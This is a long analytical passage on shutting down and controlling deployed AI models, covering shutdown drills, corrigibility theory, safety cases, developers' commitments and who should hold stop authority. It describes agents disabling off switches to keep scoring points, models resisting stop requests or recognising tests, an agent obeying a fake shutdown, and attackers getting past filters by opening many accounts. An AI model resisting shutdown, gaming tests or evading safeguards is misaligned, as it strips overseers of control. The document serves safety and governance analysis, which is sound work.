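A fake shutdown order to an AI agent may come from the other side of the world. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) also found in *ShutdownMod* that some current models stop work in response to requests that nobody with authority has sent. Perez recommends checking the sender's identity and authority through a system that the agent doesn't control. That check takes time, so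 a drill should measure the delay. The drill should also include a fake order to see whether it gets through. Staff who have stopped a healthy system because of a false alarm may hesitate the next time.

The drill should end with a restart, since people under pressure to resume may do so before they understand what went wrong. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding an intruder, and the Hugging Face break-in happened soon afterward. Perez proposes that every official stop order name the conditions for resuming and the person who certifies that the operator has met them. If agents have caused losses by acting faster than their overseers could respond, Carlucci and colleagues would require the company, before restarting, to audit everything the agents did in that time, repair the harm and redesign the system so that it can't happen again. A test team can check whether such a rule works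 by asking for permission to restart with one condition still unmet.

### When the model might not cooperate

Many shutdown drills rest on an unstated assumption that the model will cooperate. If staff stop an agent by sending it a message, the stop works only if the agent obeys. Letting the agent finish its current step before stopping has the same weakness, because the agent must then take no further steps. A fault could leave an agent unable to respond, but theorists have worried more that a capable agent would have a reason not to respond.

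In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues asked how to design an agent that shuts down when people tell it to, and that tries neither to prevent the order nor to bring it about. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing a task and none if someone uses its off switch first, which has a 10% chance of happening. The agent can expect 90 points if it leaves the switch alone, or 98 if it disables the switch and takes a 2-point penalty for doing so. An agent that only maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

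Awarding the agent points for being shut down doesn't fully solve the problem. If it expects to earn 100 points by continuing and a shutdown earns 120, it does best by provoking one. If a shutdown earns exactly 100, the agent has no reason to provoke or prevent one, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. The designers would also have to keep adjusting the award to match what the agent expected to earn by continuing.

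A penalty for disobedience has a similar problem. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scoring scale can't express a rule against ever disobeying a shutdown order, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would instead have to rank obedience above every other goal.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the problem in three theorems, which Perez summarises. They show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions on how they choose will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even if they must give up something they value to do so. Some of the qualities that make an agent useful strengthen this incentive. For example, a patient agent cares more about later results, so it has more reason to give up something now to influence whether it is still running then.

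Stuart Russell argues that an agent will reliably let people switch it off only if it remains uncertain about what they want. Vincent Conitzer suggests building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. It would do useful work as a secondary goal while it is too weak to switch itself off, and would shut itself down if it became strong enough to escape its limits. This plan depends on developers not building anything stronger afterwards, which engineers cannot guarantee.

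These arguments concern idealised agents that choose consistently, and language models may not fit that description. In experiments, models have still sometimes interfered with attempts to stop them. None of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested complied with every stop request, although most nearly always complied when they could check who had sent it. Perez classed only two of the 1,213 real-world incidents as a system resisting a stop. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, which may not have been resistance in the theorists' sense. The low count is only mildly reassuring, because few of the incidents involved agents and a more capable system might resist only when it expected to succeed.

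If people can shut a model down without its cooperation, a safety argument doesn't have to establish how often models resist. Perez points out that the program carrying out a model's commands is ordinary software, so people can stop it by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also describes shutdown as relatively straightforward as long as the AI systems are confined to data centres.

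A successful shutdown test is reliable evidence only if the model can't alter the shutdown controls. Carlucci and colleagues describe a typical developer whose coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could try to change it. A reviewer should list everything the shutdown depends on, including alerts, access keys, restart settings and logs, and check whether the model has permission to alter any of it.

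Testers can then run the drill without the model's cooperation by having one of their team take its place, with the same permissions, and try to keep the work going while staff try to stop it. This person may be less capable than the model at some things, so a successful stop is weaker evidence for a very capable model than for a simple one. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which is a reason to make practice tasks look like real work and to keep records of past drills out of its training data.

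The team should report the two results separately, for example as "the agent stopped when asked in 19 of 20 drills, and staff cut it off without its help in 12 of 12". If the developer later replaces the model, it can no longer rely on the first result, but the second remains useful as long as the new model has no more access to the controls than the old one.

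## Using a control claim in a safety argument

A safety argument that relies on a control claim has to explain why the control reduces a particular risk, because even a well-tested claim doesn't show that a deployment is safe. For example, the ability to stop a model within thirty minutes helps a lot if the harm builds up over days, but hardly at all if a single answer can cause it.

### Claim, reasoning and evidence

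Engineers call a structured safety argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: an objective, such as keeping a risk below a set limit; arguments; evidence; and a scope, which states the deployment and safeguards that the argument assumes. If a safety case relies on control, its scope should list the copies of the model that the control claim covers.

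Writers can easily leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The same mistake is easy to make with control claims. A developer might cite as evidence, "We stopped every copy in 28 minutes in November's drill." To conclude from this that the deployment is safe, the developer also has to argue that staff would notice harm, that they could then stop every copy before the harm became serious, and that no copy outside the drill could cause serious harm.

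Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show where control enters as a premise. Their invented developer offers an assistant that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm, and argues that safeguards keep the expected harm below a limit. Two of its premises are control claims:

- The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit.
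- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is in use.

The month is a placeholder for the developer's own figure, which matters because the risk can keep rising while the developer corrects the deployment. Suppose the limit is $11 million of expected damage a year, the present estimate is $6 million, and new ways around the filter could add as much as $1 million a week. A developer that needs four weeks to correct the deployment would stay below the limit, at most $10 million, but one that needs six weeks could reach $12 million, so it shouldn't release the model without stronger safeguards.

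In the premise, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote includes the time taken to notice it. If noticing the risk takes two weeks and correcting it takes another four, the whole process takes six weeks.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development, to justify a release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. Control also depends on earlier decisions, because a developer can't add an expiring licence to a copy it has already delivered. It has to decide before delivery how it will correct the model afterwards.

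### Four grounds and the control they depend on

Safety arguments for AI models mostly rest on one or more of four grounds.

| Ground | What it assumes about control |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the harm | Nobody gives it the missing ability through new tools or training |
| Safeguards prevent the harm | Someone keeps the safeguards running on every route to the model |
| The model is trustworthy | The copy in use behaves like the one that people tested |
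| People will catch and correct mistakes | Someone can see the problem and act on that copy in time |

Only the last ground openly depends on control after deployment. The others often depend on it without mentioning it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model lacks the ability to do serious damage by hacking. Even this argument needs evidence that, after release, someone is watching for new kinds of attack and the developer will revise the argument if any appear. Suppose a customer connects the model to a better hacking tool six months later. If the model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can disable the tool. If the customer has downloaded the model, the developer can revise its argument but can't change the customer's copy.

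A filter's good test score can hide how much the protection depends on control. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of disguised requests for attack code, and each attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer blocks the account after five refusals, the chance falls to about 5%, but an attacker who can open twenty accounts has a 63% chance again. Most of the protection therefore comes from blocking accounts and checking identities, which the filter can't do by itself. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing these measures separately, with another team trying to get around the identity checks.

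Testing a filter also doesn't show that it is running everywhere. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. A test on the company's main service would not have revealed this.

Arguments that a model is trustworthy usually draw on its record. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from its similarity to earlier models, which had been widely used without signs of intentional misbehavior. This is reasonable evidence about copies that Anthropic runs, but weaker evidence about a copy that someone has retrained. It also depends on people having watched the earlier models closely enough to see misbehavior, which Anthropic couldn't do on networks it couldn't access.

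The other main evidence of trustworthiness comes from tests, but models may recognize when they are being tested. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 mainly on this point. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), arguments that a model is unable to cause harm and arguments that safeguards would stop it will both eventually fail, because they work only while the model's abilities stay below some level. The paper predicts that developers of very advanced models will have to argue that the models are trustworthy. Developers may not be able to rely on correcting a model either, since one that can defeat its safeguards might also be able to hide its mistakes or hinder a shutdown.

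### What developers promise after release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out much of what the leading developers promise.

| Company | After release | Which copies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes a risk report every three to six months; keeps its safeguards as described or reports the changes | All "publicly deployed" models and some internal ones |
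| OpenAI | Investigates and contains incidents; records what would make its safety justification lapse | Models it has deployed externally, and some internal uses; nothing specific on copies that customers run |
| Google | Updates its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards as it learns from monitoring | External deployments and high-risk internal ones; may publish weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |

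All three companies promise to keep assessing risk after release, but they say much less about withdrawing a model. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In others, it would "strongly consider" a pause. It doesn't specify whether pausing deployment means withdrawing a model already in use or only holding back the next one. OpenAI has an incident response plan but doesn't commit to withdrawing a model under stated conditions. In its separate *Preparedness Framework*, it promises not to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, which is a condition for release.

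This falls short of what some researchers recommended early on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed that developers keep "the legal and technical ability to quickly roll back deployed models", for example by not publishing weights until that appears safe enough. A developer following this advice would have to consider its control over every copy of a model before giving one to anyone else.

In summer 2026, OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the Hugging Face break-in, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began rewriting its safety framework. These cases show that OpenAI will hold back models and training runs that are entirely in its own hands, but they are weak evidence of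 what it could do about a copy on a customer's machines.

#### Whether the promises cover government copies

Anthropic has reported on its government models, although its policy doesn't clearly require it to. The policy requires risk reports to cover models that are "publicly deployed", which hardly describes Claude Gov, since only people who work in classified environments can use it (The Washington Times, 2025). But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as covering "all our deployed models". Its August 2026 risk report also has a section on Claude Gov and another on AI sabotaging decisions inside major governments.

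A developer doesn't gain any power over a copy of its model by covering it in a report. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a copy is on a closed network, the developer can only warn the customer after a change like that, so it should state in its framework who will give the warning and how soon.

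OpenAI's definition of loss of control, like the EU's code of practice, refers to an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but it doesn't specify whose inability. OpenAI presumably means everyone's, because if it meant only its own, every downloaded copy of gpt-oss would have been out of control since its release. If so, a copy counts as under control as long as its operator can switch it off, and the developer needs evidence about the operator.

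### One argument in three places

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It wants to argue that deploying the model won't raise the expected damage from hacking above a set limit. Its first draft has four premises:

1. A filter blocks nearly all requests for attack code.
2. We notice when somebody gets past the filter.
3. We can then cut that person off, or withdraw the model, within an hour.
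4. Serious damage takes longer than that.

The draft needs a different repair in each of the places where the developer wants to deploy the model.

#### On the developer's own service

Here the developer can test the first three premises and may find that they hold. The fourth one fails, because an attacker may need only one working piece of attack code, and blocking the account afterwards doesn't take the code back. For this kind of harm, the developer has to replace correction with stronger testing before release:

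1. "Before release, skilled testers spent six weeks trying to get working attack code from the model. They faced the same filter and account limits as real users, and none succeeded."
2. "The filter covers every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors. We send a test request down each route every day."
3. "We block an account after five refusals, and our testers could not get around the identity checks."
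4. "We rely on cutting people off only for attacks that need the model's help for more than a day. In drills, our slowest time from first misuse to cutoff was three hours."

Control still matters in this version, but mostly for keeping the safeguards in place. If testers get attack code, the developer can't repair the argument by promising to respond faster.

#### On an air-gapped network

For a copy on a government agency's air-gapped network, the premises that "we" notice misuse and that "we" can cut people off within an hour are both false. The developer might try to compensate by testing more before delivery, but testing alone is a poor substitute. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of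 behavioral tests. Its most worrying behavior appeared only later, when Anthropic's own staff were using it under monitoring. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that safety should depend more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

On an air-gapped network, only the operator can do the monitoring, so the argument has to rest on the operator's duties and on evidence that it can meet them:

1. "We tested this version before delivery. The agency repeated the tests on its own network."
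2. "The agency runs the filter and reads the logs, with two trained people on every shift."
3. "The agency's duty officer can stop the copy within twenty minutes, and did so in a November drill that an independent inspector watched."
4. "If we find a fault, we will warn a named officer within a day. The agency keeps an older version ready to install."
5. "We can't see, stop or change this copy."

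A contract is evidence that the agency has accepted these duties, but staffing records and drill results are better evidence that it can carry them out. Pistillo and Stix suggest that agencies collect such evidence by first using a model for low-stakes work with unclassified information, then moving to riskier work in steps. If worrying behavior appeared, the model would go back for further inspection in a controlled setting. They also recommend writing the tests into the contract for a prototype, so that the company gets the full contract only if the model passes.

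The developer may never see the results of a classified drill, but it could ask for a statement from an inspector with a security clearance. If the agency refuses, the developer can honestly claim only that the duty exists.

#### With open weights

If the developer publishes the weights, the draft fails at the first premise, because users can run the model without the filter. Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. The premises about noticing misuse and withdrawing the model fail too, and there may be no operator who could take on the duties. The argument has to be complete before release:

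1. "We removed the safeguards, retrained the model to be as good at hacking as we could make it, and gave it the best tools available."
2. "Even then, it added little to what attackers can already do with models they can download."
3. "We allowed a margin for better tools and training methods, because we can't withdraw the model if they appear."

The comparison with existing models is the weakest part of the argument. If each new open model raises the expected damage from hacking by only 5% over the previous one, the expected damage is more than 60% higher after ten releases, although each developer could truthfully say that it had added little. A developer should therefore also estimate the total risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to report the absolute risk even when its own models add relatively little to it.

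Some people argue that open models offset their dangers by helping society defend itself, for instance by letting more people find and fix software flaws. Clymer and colleagues mention this possibility but don't examine it. A developer could add this benefit as a premise, but would need evidence that defenders will fix the flaws before attackers use them.

### Checking that a company's statements agree

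A developer may be tempted to describe its control differently to customers and to the public. Customers with secrets want to hear that the developer can't see or touch their copy of the model, while the public wants to hear that the developer can stop a dangerous model. The developer should not tell customers that it can't intervene and tell the public that it can, unless the two statements are about different copies.

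A reviewer can check whether a company's statements about control are consistent by collecting what it has told customers, courts, regulators and the public, and rewriting each statement as a full control claim. Statements about the same copy at the same time should then agree. This will resolve many apparent contradictions. For example, Anthropic told a court that it couldn't shut down Claude on the military's systems, and three months later it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone. These are consistent because Anthropic ran Fable 5 itself or could ask a cloud company to remove it.

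Other statements are consistent but still likely to mislead. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Department and other national security agencies. According to Anthropic's evidence in court, pausing deployment wouldn't stop the military's copies, but someone who read the statement alongside Anthropic's policy might reasonably assume it would. The company could prevent this misunderstanding by adding a sentence to its policy that lists the copies a pause wouldn't stop.

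The same check applies to customers. An agency shouldn't tell a court that its supplier could switch off a model during an operation if it has told its own safety reviewers that the supplier has no access.

Passing this check doesn't show that the statements are true, since a company can be vague or consistently wrong. The right answer can also change, for example when a developer's engineers start working at a customer's site.

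### Who should hold control

A reviewer also has to ask whether the party that holds control is the right one to hold it.

Developers have a good claim to control over a deployed model because they usually know most about how it fails. They can also spot misuse that spans many customers and train a corrected version. But they lose revenue and fall behind competitors when a model isn't running. The decision may also rest with very few people. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and a trust with a role in the company's governance must also approve the report if its case depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' models.

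Operators see the results of a model's actions and often answer for them. A hospital, unlike the developer, knows which patients would suffer if its triage model stopped. In military use, the objection to giving a vendor a veto also supports operator control. But the operator may be the one misusing the model. If an agency uses its copy against the public, a stop button that only the agency can press doesn't protect the public.

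Governments can make rules for every company in a country, and in a democracy voters can remove a government. But *Who Can Say No?* points out that governments' power stops at the border, and that they depend on companies they regulate. Governments are also major customers, as the dispute over Claude showed, so a government could be judging its own use of a model.

Any party that could stop every copy of a widely used model would hold a great deal of power. If hospitals, banks and ministries relied on the model, that party could threaten to shut it down, and so could anyone who broke into the party's systems. A developer could also gain power without outsiders noticing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry that developers will keep their most capable models for internal use and let them automate AI research. A company could then become powerful enough to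 disrupt democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up two oversight bodies for internal deployment and share more information with government agencies. The companies would presumably appoint their own overseers.

These worries are the main reason to divide control. *Who Can Say No?* separates the abilities to build and to check a system from the authority to stop it. At present, companies build AI systems and make the decisions about them, while independent evaluators can only examine the systems and give warnings. For example, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could criticize the report publicly but had no power to hold up a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about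 Google, that the company still relies on its own judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes moving in stages. A company would first publish who holds each power, then give an outside supervisor a contractual right to stop a system. Eventually, a law would make the arrangement binding. Banking supervision also began with an agreement among the supervised institutions. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, probably through national regulation, though it hasn't given any outsider that power over its own models.

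Dividing control could make it slower, or leave each party waiting for another to act. How serious this is depends on how many parties have to agree. Suppose the developer, the operator and a public supervisor each have the technical means to stop a model. Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of failing to act when a stop is necessary, and a 1% chance each year of wrongly ordering one.

| Who can order a stop | Chance that a necessary stop fails | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
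|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Only all three together | 27% | 0.0001% |

With these invented figures, requiring any two of the three parties to agree on a stop leads to fewer missed stops and fewer unnecessary ones than relying on one party. Letting any one of them order a stop suits a model whose mistakes are deadly but whose absence is only inconvenient, such as one that controls a chemical plant with a safe manual mode. For a model that an emergency service can't do without, requiring two to agree may be better.

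The calculation assumes that the parties make their mistakes independently. If the operator and the supervisor both rely on the developer's alerts, one missed alert leaves all three unaware of the problem. On an air-gapped network, the developer and the supervisor may be unable to stop the copy. The agency could station an outside inspector in the facility with access to the logs and authority to order a shutdown, but it would have to accept that someone outside its chain of command could interrupt its work.
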